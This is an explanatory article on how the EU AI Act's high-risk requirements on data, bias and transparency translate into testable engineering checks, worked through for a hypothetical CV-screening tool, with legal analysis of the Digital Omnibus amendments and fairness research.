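# Transparency and fairness under the EU AI Act: from legal requirements to engineering checks

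## How the AI Act regulates high-risk systems

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. It applies to companies and public bodies that sell or use AI systems in the EU, and to those elsewhere whose systems produce output that people use in the EU. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

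The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview for the public, describes four levels of risk for AI systems. The Act bans nine practices outright, including social scoring, and places almost no requirements on most other systems. The two levels in between are limited risk, where makers mainly have to tell people that they are dealing with AI, and high risk, where systems may go on sale only if they meet a long list of requirements. The Commission uses hiring as an example of why rules are needed. When nobody can find out why a system rejected an applicant, it is hard to tell whether the applicant was unfairly disadvantaged.

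### Product-safety law for software

The Act regulates high-risk AI systems much as EU law regulates toys and lifts. Decision 768/2008/EC (European Union, 2008) set out the template for such laws. The law contains only essential requirements, which describe in general terms what a safe product must achieve. Standards bodies then write harmonised standards with the technical detail, such as test methods and limits. Before selling a product, the manufacturer carries out a conformity assessment, which shows whether the product meets the requirements, and then affixes the CE mark. Manufacturers need not follow a harmonised standard, but those who do gain a legal presumption that their product conforms.

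According to the preamble of the 2008 decision, legislators should still word essential requirements precisely enough that someone can assess conformity "even in the absence of harmonised standards", with the level of detail depending on the sector. A preamble is not binding, so a vague requirement remains law. But it is fair to apply this test to the AI Act, whose harmonised standards are late.

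The AI Act protects fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination, as well as health and safety. The hazards of a lift are physical, and engineers have long agreed on how to measure the load on a cable, but there is no comparable unit for measuring harm to fundamental rights.

### Which systems are high-risk, and who answers for them

*Article 6*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, sets out two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. The first applies when the system is a product covered by one of the product laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. Software that guides a surgical robot is a typical case. The second applies when the system's use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment,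 essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice and democratic processes.

A system listed in Annex III is not considered high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm. Article 6(3) limits this exemption to four kinds of task: performing a narrow procedural step, improving work that a human has already finished, checking past human decisions for patterns, or preparing for an assessment that someone else will make. A system that profiles people, meaning it evaluates their personal characteristics by automated means, never qualifies. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasons and register the system.

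Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* explains that the provider specifies this purpose. Sales materials and promotional statements count as well as the manual, under the definition in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act.

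Suppose a software company trains a model that scores job applicants by comparing their CVs with a job description. An employer buys the tool, and its recruiters mostly read the highest-ranked applications. Annex III covers this tool because it lists systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates" (quoted by the law firm Ropes & Gray). The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples, classifies an almost identical tool as high-risk even though recruiters can review and override its rankings, because the scores are a primary input to their decision. *Employment Spotlight*, a commentary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, likewise concludes from the Commission's draft guidelines that having a human in the loop does not by itself take a hiring tool out of the high-risk class.

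The Commission exempts software that extracts information from CVs and files it in a database for recruiters to search, but adding a single feature, such as a button that sorts applicants by fit, could make that software high-risk. A tool that helps an applicant tailor a CV to a vacancy falls outside the employment category altogether, since the applicant controls it and only the applicant sees the advice.

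The Act splits responsibility between two main roles, the provider and the deployer. The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work. Here the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. Most of the duties fall on the provider. The employer has fewer duties, mainly to follow the instructions, assign people to oversee the tool and monitor how it performs.

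An employer that commissions its own screening tool and uses it under its own name is a provider as well, because putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. An employer can also become a provider by turning a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants. Under the Omnibus, the original supplier must then hand over technical documentation, describe known failure modes and give access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out any conversion into a high-risk system.

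### The requirements and the provider's own assessment

The essential requirements for high-risk systems are in Articles 8 to 15. In a line each, from the amended text in EduVerse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, they are:

- Article 8, compliance: the system must meet all the requirements that follow, in view of its intended purpose and the state of the art.
- Article 9, risk management: the provider must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and test the system before sale.
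- Article 10, data: the data for training and testing must meet quality criteria, and the provider must examine them for bias.
- Article 11, technical documentation: the provider must compile a file that demonstrates compliance and keep it up to date.
- Article 12, record-keeping: the system must be able to log events automatically.
- Article 13, transparency: deployers must be able to interpret the output, and must receive instructions for use.
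- Article 14, human oversight: people must be able to monitor the system, disregard its output and stop it.
- Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity: the system must reach an appropriate level of each and perform consistently over its lifecycle.

For most Annex III systems, the provider alone decides whether the system meets these requirements. In seven of the eight areas, including employment, Article 43 prescribes "internal control", a procedure that doesn't involve a notified body (SpringLex's copy of the article, 2024). A notified body is an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. SpringLex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* (2024) lists three steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation to judge whether the system meets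 the essential requirements, and checks that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation.

So the company that trained the CV-screening model, chose the tests and wrote the file also decides whether the system complies. Nobody outside the company has to read that file before the first sale. Market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that enforce the Act, can demand it later. Since the Omnibus, equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain it through these regulators.

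Biometrics is the only Annex III area in which a notified body may have to take part. A biometrics provider that has applied harmonised standards may choose internal control instead, according to the text of Article 43 in the legal database Better Regulation. Systems on the Annex I route follow the procedure in the relevant product law. Some of those laws let a manufacturer proceed without an outside body. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer may use that option only after applying harmonised standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, that cover all the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. Where neither is available, the manufacturer must use an outside body, which costs more.

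EduVerse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of most duties, including those on high-risk systems, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities misleading information. The limit is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized firms, and the Omnibus extended the lower limit to slightly larger companies. For breaching a high-risk duty, a group with a turnover of €1 billion therefore risks a fine of up to €30 million, and a small firm with €20 million risks up to €600,000. A provider can be fined this much for falling short of an "appropriate" level that no authority had quantified beforehand.

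### The postponed timetable

None of these duties on high-risk systems applies yet. The original Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Annex III systems, such as the CV-screening tool, and 2 August 2027 for Annex I systems. The Omnibus postponed the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The Parliament approved the Omnibus on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first of the original dates. The Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the separate machinery regulation, also by 2 August 2028.

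The European Union explains in the preamble that it postponed the rules because complying by the original date would have been needlessly expensive. Standards, the Commission's substitute specifications, guidance and the national authorities that will enforce the rules were all behind schedule.

A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a given type and model before the new date can also keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A CV-screening tool that reaches the market in mid-2027 could remain exempt from those requirements for years. But a company that keeps improving its model will eventually have to decide whether a change is "significant", and the article gives no measure for that either.

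*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, by the legal scholar Raposo (2026), calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" and concludes that they mostly gave the EU more time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. The conclusion about time also holds for critics who only want clearer requirements, because the Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 9 or Articles 12 to 15.

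### What an engineer needs from a rule

Software companies usually keep changing their products after release. Developers fix a fault, retrain the model on newer data or change a setting. An automated release pipeline, known as CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery), then builds the new version, tests it and installs it on the servers that customers use. The pipeline may run several times a day.

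A release gate is a test in that sequence that can stop it. If the new version fails, the old one stays in service until someone deals with the problem. For the CV-screening tool, a gate could run each new model on a stored set of past applications and block it if its rankings were less accurate than the old model's.

A monitoring threshold applies to live data after release. Software regularly calculates a figure, such as the share of applicants that the tool shortlists each week, and alerts a member of staff when the figure crosses a limit. The alert does not establish that anything is wrong, since the figure may have changed because the employer advertised a different kind of job.

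Product-safety law centres on the first sale, but AI systems can keep changing after it. The Act addresses this with the concept of substantial modification, a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Such a change requires a new assessment, so someone has to decide whether each new version is a substantial modification.

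To write a gate or set an alarm, an engineer needs five things from a rule: a quantity to measure, a method for measuring it, data to measure it on, a pass/fail threshold, and a consequence for failing. An ordinary rule about website speed has all five. The quantity is page load time, the method is timing from the click to the finished page, and the data are a thousand recorded visits. The threshold might be two seconds for 95% of those visits, and the consequence is that a slower version is not released.

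A few provisions of the AI Act come close to specifying an engineering check. Under Article 12, a system that identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric traits must log, at a minimum, the start and end of each use, the database it searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. An engineer can run a search and check the log for these entries.

Article 15 is much harder to turn into a test. It requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" without specifying what to measure, how to measure it, what data to use or what score is high enough. In a CV-screening tool, accuracy could mean agreement with experienced recruiters or success in predicting who does well in the job, and the two may favour different applicants. The provider must declare its accuracy metrics and levels in the instructions for use, and Article 9 requires testing against "prior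 defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The provider must therefore set a threshold before it runs the test, but it chooses the number itself. Without a harmonised standard, an inspector can establish that the provider set a threshold and that the system met it, but has only the word "appropriate" to judge whether the threshold was high enough.

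## What the Act requires on data and bias

Article 10 contains the Act's main rules on data. It covers the training data a model learns from, the validation data developers use to adjust it, and the testing data they use to evaluate the finished system. For the CV-screening tool, all of these might come from one archive of past applications, each labelled with the recruiters' decision. Paragraph 2 lists what a provider must do with its data, paragraph 3 sets quality standards for the data, and paragraph 4 requires the data to take account of the setting where customers will use the tool.

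Some newer tools send each CV to a large language model that another company trained. Under paragraph 6, a provider whose development involves no training of AI models has these duties only for its testing data. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) applies this paragraph to a recruitment tool built on a third-party model without further training. This reading suits the provider, who cannot inspect the model's training data and receives only high-level information about it from the model's maker. But paragraph 1 covers systems that "make use of techniques involving the training of AI models", and it doesn't specify who must do the training. If this reading is right, Article 10 doesn't cover a bias that the language model absorbed from its training data unless the provider's tests expose it.

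### The data practices

Article 10(2) lists eight matters that a provider's data practices must cover. Points (a) to (c) concern design choices, the collection and origin of the data, and preparation such as cleaning and labelling. For personal data, the provider must also consider the original purpose of collection. That matters here because the people in the archive sent in their CVs to get a job, and few would have expected a software company to train a model on those CVs. Under point (d), the provider must formulate its assumptions, in particular about what the data are supposed to measure. Under point (e), it must assess whether it has enough suitable data.

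An automated check can confirm that every data set has a file stating its source, date and purpose, and that nobody has altered the data since, but it can't judge what the file says. The choice between recruiters' decisions and later success in the job affects what accuracy means, and it is also a choice of label for the training data. A model trained on interview invitations learns to imitate recruiters, while one trained on job reviews learns only from people the employer hired. Software can't determine which label better identifies good applicants.

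Of the remaining points, (f) requires providers to examine their data for "possible biases" that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Point (g) requires "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" those biases. Point (h) requires providers to identify gaps or shortcomings in the data that prevent compliance with the Act, and to work out how to address them. This gives providers an incentive not to record gaps they cannot close, because such a record would document that their system does not comply.

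Punzi and colleagues, researchers in Pisa and staff of the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, turned Articles 9 to 15 and the Act's annex on technical documentation into 488 questions for providers of recruitment tools. Under point (f), they ask whether postal codes, schools or employment gaps could act as proxies, features that indirectly reveal a protected characteristic. Under point (g), they ask what the provider does about a bias before release, and suggest re-weighting the data or letting the tool abstain. Under point (h), they ask for which jobs and groups the data are sparse. A team could work through these questions in a design review, but the ones on data practices have no pass marks.

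An outside reviewer might not ask for pass marks either. In *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026), a paper on practitioners' difficulties with data quality, one practitioner recounts requests for "evidence of accuracy checks, bias assessments" and records of how the team handled the data. A provider can meet such a request by showing that it ran the checks, even if nobody has agreed how good the data must be.

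### Data quality and representativeness

Article 10(3) requires data sets to be relevant to the system's purpose, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. Where applicable, their statistical properties must also be appropriate for the groups of people on whom customers will use the system.

Errors and missing values are the easiest part for an engineer to check. Software can count duplicate applications, impossible dates and empty fields, and it should do so by group as well as in total. For example, a program that extracts text from CVs might lose 2% of all entries but 15% of foreign qualifications, which the total alone would not show. The provider still has to decide how many errors are tolerable, because "to the best extent possible" sets no numerical limit.

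Recital 67 in the Act's preamble extends the quality standard to labels, which are harder to check. One common check is to have two recruiters rate the same CVs independently and measure how often they agree beyond chance. Cohen's kappa measures this as (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). If each recruiter approves 30% of the CVs, they would agree on 58% by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is about 0.52, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A high kappa shows that the labels are consistent, but they may still be unfair, because two recruiters can agree while both underrating applicants with foreign names.

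To test whether data are representative, an engineer compares each group's share of the data with its share of a reference population. Suppose women make up 25% of an archive of applications for programming jobs. The archive matches recent applicants if women made up 25% of them too. But 25% is slightly low compared with a 30% share of graduates with relevant degrees, and it is half of women's share of the working-age population. The Act refers to the people on whom the system will be used, which suggests comparing the archive with applicants. Yet past discrimination may have shaped the applicant pool, if women stopped applying to employers who rarely hired them.

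The provider must also decide how closely the data has to match. A standard significance test can't settle this, because its result depends on the size of the data set. A shortfall of one percentage point is statistically significant in an archive of 100,000 CVs, even if it makes no practical difference, while a shortfall of five points in an archive of 200 is not significant. The engineer therefore has to choose a tolerance, such as two points either way, and justify it on other grounds.

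Disparities are also hard to detect in small groups. If 2% of applicants belong to a particular minority, a proportional test set of 1,000 applications contains 20 of them. Suppose the tool shortlists six of the 20, or 30%. The margin of error on that rate is about plus or minus 20 percentage points, so the test can reveal only a very large disparity. With 400 members of the group, the margin falls to about 4.5 points, but a proportional sample would then need 20,000 applications. A provider can instead add extra applications from the minority, but this makes the test set less representative in the ordinary sense. Article 10(3) leaves room for this because a combination of data sets may meet the standard. A provider can keep one proportional set for measuring overall accuracy and a second set, with the extra minority applications, for comparing groups.

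Each group's share of the training data is easy to compute, but it may not be the most important thing to check. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) deliberately damaged the training data for eight prediction tasks, including income, reoffending and disease in chest X-rays. They tested the resulting models on an undamaged random sample. Their main measure was the gap between two groups in how often the model gave the favourable result to people who deserved it.

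Removing the entire disadvantaged group from the training data widened this gap significantly in only two of the eight tasks. Corrupting the labels widened it far more. In the income task, the gap between men and women was 0.08 with intact data and 0.21 with no women in the training data. It also reached 0.21 when the team kept all the women but relabelled a fifth of the high-earning women as low earners. Relabelling all the high-earning women raised it to 0.55.

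The strength of the proxies helps explain the differences between tasks, because a model can't easily learn a bias against one group alone if the remaining features barely reveal who belongs to it. Ceccon and colleagues trained a second model to predict each person's group from those features and scored it on a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). In the income task it scored 0.93 for sex. In the two tasks where it scored below 0.7, corrupted labels had no significant effect on the gap, even when the corruption was heaviest.

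These results come mostly from old American data sets, and none of the tasks was hiring. The "undamaged" sample was a random part of the original data, so it kept any bias already there. The researchers warn that the findings do not justify neglecting under-represented groups, and recommend using scarce data on them for testing rather than training. Still, the experiment suggests that a provider could meet the most measurable requirement in Article 10(3), that data be "representative", without correcting the more harmful flaw in its labels. Ceccon and colleagues propose measures for all three problems, but no thresholds separating mild from excessive bias. They also acknowledge that it may be impossible to tell biased data from accurate data on groups that really differ.

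Article 10(4) requires data sets to take into account the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of use, as far as the intended purpose requires. A tool trained on Dutch CVs may misread Portuguese job titles and degrees. Once someone has decided which differences matter, an engineer can count the applications from each country and compare the tool's accuracy across countries. Punzi and colleagues also ask about differences in how candidates present themselves, including their use of AI. An archive from 2021 contains few applications written with a chatbot, so it could be out of date even if it represents the right country.

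### When outputs become training data

A screening tool can influence the data used to train its successor. Suppose it ranks 1,000 applicants and recruiters interview the top 100. The employer hires ten and reviews their work after a year. The next training set contains job reviews for only those ten people, all ranked in the tool's top 100. If the tool wrongly marked down people with career breaks, hardly any of them will appear among the successful employees, and the new data will seem to confirm the mistake.

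Article 15(4) addresses such feedback loops in systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. Providers must develop these systems to eliminate the risk of biased outputs influencing later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and must address any loops with appropriate mitigation measures. It is unclear whether this covers a provider who retrains the model in-house and releases a new version every quarter. Article 10(2)(f) partly fills this gap, because its duty to examine data for bias applies "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", whether or not the system continues to learn.

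An engineer can trace how many of the new labels depend on the tool's earlier scores. The employer could also interview a small random sample of applicants, regardless of rank, to find out what the tool misses. These interviews take recruiters' time, and the Act does not specify how much time a provider should ask its customers to set aside.

### What an engineer can test

The table applies each duty to the CV-screening tool. The checks in the second column can run automatically, but many need the decision in the third column before they can return a pass or fail.

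| Duty | What an engineer can test directly | What someone must choose first | What no test settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design, origin and preparation of data, 10(2)(a)–(c) | Whether each data set has a recorded source, date and purpose; how often the CV reader extracts entries correctly | Which records to keep; which extraction errors matter | Whether the design choices were sound |
| Assumptions, 10(2)(d) | How well interview invitations match later job reviews | Which label stands for a "good applicant" | What a good applicant is |
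| Quantity and suitability, 10(2)(e) | Number of applications per job type and group; margin of error for each | The smallest difference the test must be able to detect | Whether past hiring is a suitable guide to future hiring |
| Examination for bias, 10(2)(f) | How well postal code, school or career gaps predict group membership; how labels differ between groups | Which groups and combinations of groups to compare | Whether a difference reflects past discrimination or a real difference in qualifications |
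| Measures against bias, 10(2)(g) | The same figures before and after the correction | How much accuracy to give up, if any | Whether the measures were "appropriate" |
| Gaps in the data, 10(2)(h) | Groups or job types with few or no applications | The minimum number for each | Whether the provider should sell the tool despite a gap |
| Relevant and representative, 10(3) | Group shares against a reference population | Which population, which groups, how close | Whether the reference population is itself fair |
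| Free of errors and complete, 10(3) | Missing values, duplicates, impossible dates; agreement between recruiters | Acceptable error rate and level of agreement | Whether recruiters who agree are right |
| Setting of use, 10(4) | Number of applications and accuracy by country, language and type of employer | Which differences in setting matter | Whether the tool will suit a future customer |
| Feedback loops, 15(4) | Share of new labels that depend on earlier scores | How many applicants to review regardless of score | How well the people whom nobody hired would have done |

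### Sensitive data for detecting bias

Several of these checks require the provider to know which group each applicant belongs to. Deleting that information does not make a tool fair, because a model can infer a person's sex from a name, as Ceccon and colleagues point out, or from a combination of other details. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) also describes removing sensitive attributes as ineffective. It describes the shortage of such data caused by regulation as a hurdle to building fair systems.

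The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. These categories include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not among them, so a provider can compare men with women, or younger with older applicants, under the ordinary rules on personal data. But it normally needs an exception to compare ethnic groups, or people with and without a disability.

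Article 10(5) of the original AI Act created an exception that let providers of high-risk systems process special categories of personal data where "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this paragraph with a wider Article 4a. The Commission presented the change as a way to ease compliance with data protection law, according to a copy of the proposal published by the Council of the EU. The proposal would have opened the exception to providers and deployers of all AI systems and models. It would also have lowered the standard to "necessary" for providers of high-risk systems and "necessary and proportionate" for everyone else.

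The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, supported the extension in principle but objected to the weaker wording. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), they asked the legislators to restore the requirement of strict necessity throughout. For systems outside the high-risk class, they wanted to limit the exception to biases whose effects were serious enough to justify using such data. They also asked for examples and for a clear statement of whether the new article imposed a duty.

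The legislators accepted most of this. Article 4a, as enacted in July 2026, covers all providers and deployers but requires strict necessity from each. It has no separate test of seriousness, but outside the provider's own work on high-risk systems, it is limited to the same harmful biases as Article 10(2)(f). The preamble gives the example of tools that assess applications for public permits and licences. The article also states that these additional users have no obligation to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems still have that obligation under Article 10.

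Moving the exception from Article 10(5) to Article 4a also makes it available sooner. Article 10(5) was in the chapter on high-risk systems, which Annex III providers need not follow until December 2027. Article 4a is in the Act's first chapter, which already applies, so the maker of the CV-screening tool can rely on the exception now, while it prepares for the high-risk duties.

The consolidated text in EduVerse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* sets six conditions, which apply on top of the GDPR:

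- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective for detecting and correcting the bias.
- Technical measures limit re-use and protect the data with state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, under confidentiality obligations, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
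- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it strictly needed the data and why other data would not do.

The condition on other data obliges a provider to consider less intrusive tests. For example, the provider could write artificial CVs, change only the names from typically Dutch to typically Turkish, and check whether the scores change. This test does not require any real person's ethnicity, but it would miss a tool that ignores names and penalises schools or career paths that are more common in one group. To find that, the provider needs real applications with real group membership. The last condition requires the provider to record this reasoning.

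Keeping the data from other parties is harder when two companies share the work. The provider has the duty to examine bias, but the employer deals with applicants and can ask them about their ethnicity. Read literally, the condition prevents the employer from passing the answers on. The employer may run the comparison itself under Article 4a but does not have to. The provider could instead send its test software to the employer and get back only totals for each group. Recital 69 mentions technology of this kind, which brings the algorithm to the data. This approach works only if the employer cooperates and enough applicants are willing to answer.

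Deletion conflicts with the way software teams test. A release gate that compares ethnic groups needs the same labelled test set for every version, so the team wants to keep that set for as long as it sells the product. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. It argues that the exception is written for a developer who brings in sensitive data briefly, measures the bias and deletes the data, whereas agents need continual checks for bias. A provider could plausibly argue that it has not "corrected" the bias as long as each new version might bring it back, but a data protection authority might disagree, and the retention period would still need a limit. Keeping too much data and testing too little can each lead to a penalty, under different laws.

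### What counts as bias, and where to look for it

The Act requires providers to search for bias but defines neither bias nor fairness. Meding (2025), in *It's complicated*, finds no common understanding of bias that could fill the gap, and cites one survey that distinguishes 21 kinds. Without a legal definition, Meding uses one that the Commission used in 2021, which describes bias as systematic and repeatable errors that create unfair outcomes. The definition that Ceccon and colleagues use, from a 2021 document of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), concerns properties of data that make a system perform better or worse for different groups.

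These definitions can lead to different conclusions about the same tool. Suppose past recruiters underrated women, and the CV-screening tool reproduces their decisions with 90% accuracy for both sexes, shortlisting 30% of the men and 15% of the women. A check based on the ISO wording that measures accuracy against those decisions would find no bias. Under the Commission's wording, the provider would have to ask whether the outcome is unfair. An engineer programming the check has to choose one definition, or test for both and decide what to do if the results differ.

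Article 10(2)(f) narrows the search to biases likely to have certain consequences, including discrimination prohibited by EU law. To know which statistical differences count, the provider therefore has to consult discrimination law, which has its own tests and permits some differences in outcome if there is a good enough justification. Meding notes that this is difficult in practice because the provider must judge from the data whether a bias is likely to lead to discrimination, and it is very hard to predict what a large model will do in an individual case.

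A second difficulty is that Article 10 concerns data sets, while applicants suffer discrimination through a system's outputs, such as a low score. Meding argues that, on a strict reading, the duty to examine bias covers only the training, validation and testing data. The usual fairness measures, which compare outcomes between groups, would then not apply directly, and the duty would not cover bias that arises from the algorithm's design. Article 15(4) concerns outputs, but only those that feed back into a system that continues to learn. Meding holds that general discrimination law still applies to the outputs the Act doesn't cover, and that more research is needed on whether that law can be reconciled with the Act's product-safety approach.

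Punzi and colleagues, who include both lawyers and computer scientists, read Article 10 more broadly. They ask providers to test for bias at every stage, from reading the CV to screening the applicant, and to check whether error rates differ significantly between protected groups. Providers cannot do this by examining a data set alone. In their experiments, Ceccon and colleagues treat flaws in the data as warning signs and confirm the harm in the model's predictions.

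The broader reading fits better with the rest of the Act. A provider can hardly judge whether a bias is "likely to" lead to discrimination without running the system, and testing data exist for that purpose. Other provisions also support examining the system's outputs. Article 9 requires the provider to identify risks to fundamental rights, including discrimination. The annex on technical documentation, as Meding also notes, requires the provider to document the metrics it used to measure "potentially discriminatory impacts". A provider that examined its archive thoroughly but never compared the tool's scores between groups would struggle to complete that part of the documentation.

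The strict reading would also give the employer more freedom than the maker of the CV-screening tool to use sensitive data for bias testing, even though the Act obliges only the maker to test. Article 4a ties the provider's permission to the bias checks in Article 10(2)(f) and (g). If those checks covered only data sets, the maker might be allowed to use ethnicity data to inspect its archive but not to compare the tool's shortlisting rates. The employer's permission has no such link to Article 10. The legislators probably did not intend this difference, but no court has yet ruled on the point.

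## What the Act requires on transparency

Other people can act on a provider's data checks and test results only if they can see them. The Act gives different information to different people. Authorities can obtain a technical file, and deployers receive instructions for use. People affected by a decision receive a notice and can ask for an explanation, and the public can consult an EU database. A rejected job applicant mostly learns what the employer passes on, and the employer depends on the provider for information about the system.

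People use "transparency" to mean different things. Documentation describes how the provider built and tested the system, for example which archive it used to train the CV-screening tool and how often the tool agreed with recruiters. An explanation of the model's general workings describes what usually drives the scores, for example that experience counts for more than education. An explanation of one decision describes why a particular applicant got their score, for example that they scored 44, below the employer's cutoff of 60 for an invitation, because the tool found no degree in their CV. A provider with excellent documentation can still be unable to explain that applicant's score.

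### The technical file for authorities

The European Commission's *Article 11* requires the provider to have the technical documentation ready before the system goes on sale. The documentation must be clear and comprehensive enough for national authorities and notified bodies to assess whether the system complies.

The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the contents of the technical documentation. Much of it is factual, such as software versions, system architecture, the origin of the data, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The provider must also explain what it designed the system to optimise for, which trade-offs it made to comply, and why its performance metrics are appropriate for this system. The maker of the CV-screening tool, for example, would have to justify measuring agreement with recruiters rather than success in the job. This is the closest the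 Act comes to making a provider justify its choice of metric, but the annex doesn't indicate what would count as a good justification.

A provider must list in the file any harmonised standards it has applied. If it has applied none, it must describe its own solutions in detail, which makes the file longer when standards are late. Since the Omnibus, small and medium-sized firms and slightly larger ones may present the Annex IV information on a simplified form. The Commission has to design this form, and notified bodies have to accept it.

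### The logs

Explanations and investigations depend on a record of what the system did. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires automatic logs of events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's own monitoring. It sets minimum log entries only for remote biometric identification, so the maker of a CV-screening tool decides for itself which events are relevant. The European standards bodies' draft standard on logging should supply more detail.

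The appliedAI Institute, a German non-profit, advises engineers to record inputs, outputs, timestamps, expected outputs and any changes users make. An engineer can test most of this before release. They can send 100 invented applications through the tool, check that the log contains 100 complete entries, and then rerun a logged application through the same model version to see whether it gets the same score.

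*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of system events are not enough when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from poor delegation or oversight rather than a single faulty output. The CV tool's log might show that an applicant received a score of 44 from model version 3.1 at 10:02. It would not show whether a recruiter then read the CV or rejected everyone who scored below 60 without reading their CVs. Article 12 concerns the functioning of the system, so it is doubtful that the provider must record what the recruiter did. But without such a record, an employer will find it hard to explain later what role the tool played.

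The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. If an applicant starts a legal challenge after eight months, the employer may already have deleted the relevant log entry. But keeping all logs for longer is complicated because they contain personal data.

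### The instructions for deployers

Article 13 of the Act requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The article sets no numerical threshold, but it gives a partial test by requiring a type and degree of transparency that helps the provider and the deployer meet their own obligations. Under Article 26, the employer, as deployer, must oversee and monitor the tool, check that any input data it controls are relevant and representative, and suspend its use if there is reason to think the tool presents a risk. A recruiter who has read the instructions should therefore be able to do these things.

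A provider could test that by giving 20 recruiters the instructions and ten sample results, three of them with a planted fault, such as a work history that the tool failed to read, and counting how many recruiters notice. This test supplies a quantity, a method and data, but the provider still has to choose the pass mark and the recruiters. The choice of recruiters matters because a large company's hiring department can understand instructions that confuse the owner of a small shop.

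The instructions must be concise, complete, correct and clear. Conciseness and completeness conflict, because few recruiters will finish a document that describes every limitation the provider knows of.

Article 13(3) lists 12 items that the instructions must contain. A script can check that there is text under each heading, but six of the items have a qualifier such as "where applicable" or "when appropriate". If one of those six is missing, the script can't determine whether the provider forgot it or had good reason to leave it out. The table shows what an engineer can check besides whether each item is present.

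| Item in Article 13(3) | What a test can compare it with | What depends on the reader or on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's identity and contact details, (a) | Company register | Very little |
| Intended purpose, (b)(i) | Technical file | Whether the employer recognises a use outside that purpose |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, (b)(ii) | Test reports for the version on sale | Whether the employer understands what the figures measure |
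| Circumstances that may create risks, (b)(iii) | Tests that reproduce the listed circumstances | Whether the list is complete, and whether recruiters would recognise the circumstances |
| Capabilities for explaining output, (b)(iv), where applicable | The tool's scores after a change to the stated reasons | Whether recruiters understand the explanations |
| Performance for specific people or groups, (b)(v), when appropriate | Test results by group | Whether leaving it out is justified; which differences matter |
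| Input specifications or information on data sets, (b)(vi), when appropriate | The tool's behaviour on files inside and outside the specification | Whether the employer can tell that its own applicants differ |
| Information for interpreting output, (b)(vii), where applicable | Worked examples run through the tool | Nearly everything |
| Changes planned in advance, (c), if any | Record of released versions | Whether the employer understands their effect |
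| Human oversight measures, (d) | Whether the override and stop functions work | Whether recruiters use them |
| Hardware, lifetime and maintenance, (e) | A trial on the stated hardware | Whether someone carries out the maintenance |
| Handling of logs, (f), where relevant | A trial export of the logs | Whether the employer's staff can read them |

The clearest use for a test of truth is checking accuracy figures. If the instructions state 91% agreement with recruiters and the latest report shows 88%, a release gate can stop the new version until someone corrects the instructions. But a correct figure can still mislead. If recruiters reject 85% of applicants, a program that rejected everyone would agree with them 85% of the time, only six percentage points less than the stated 91%.

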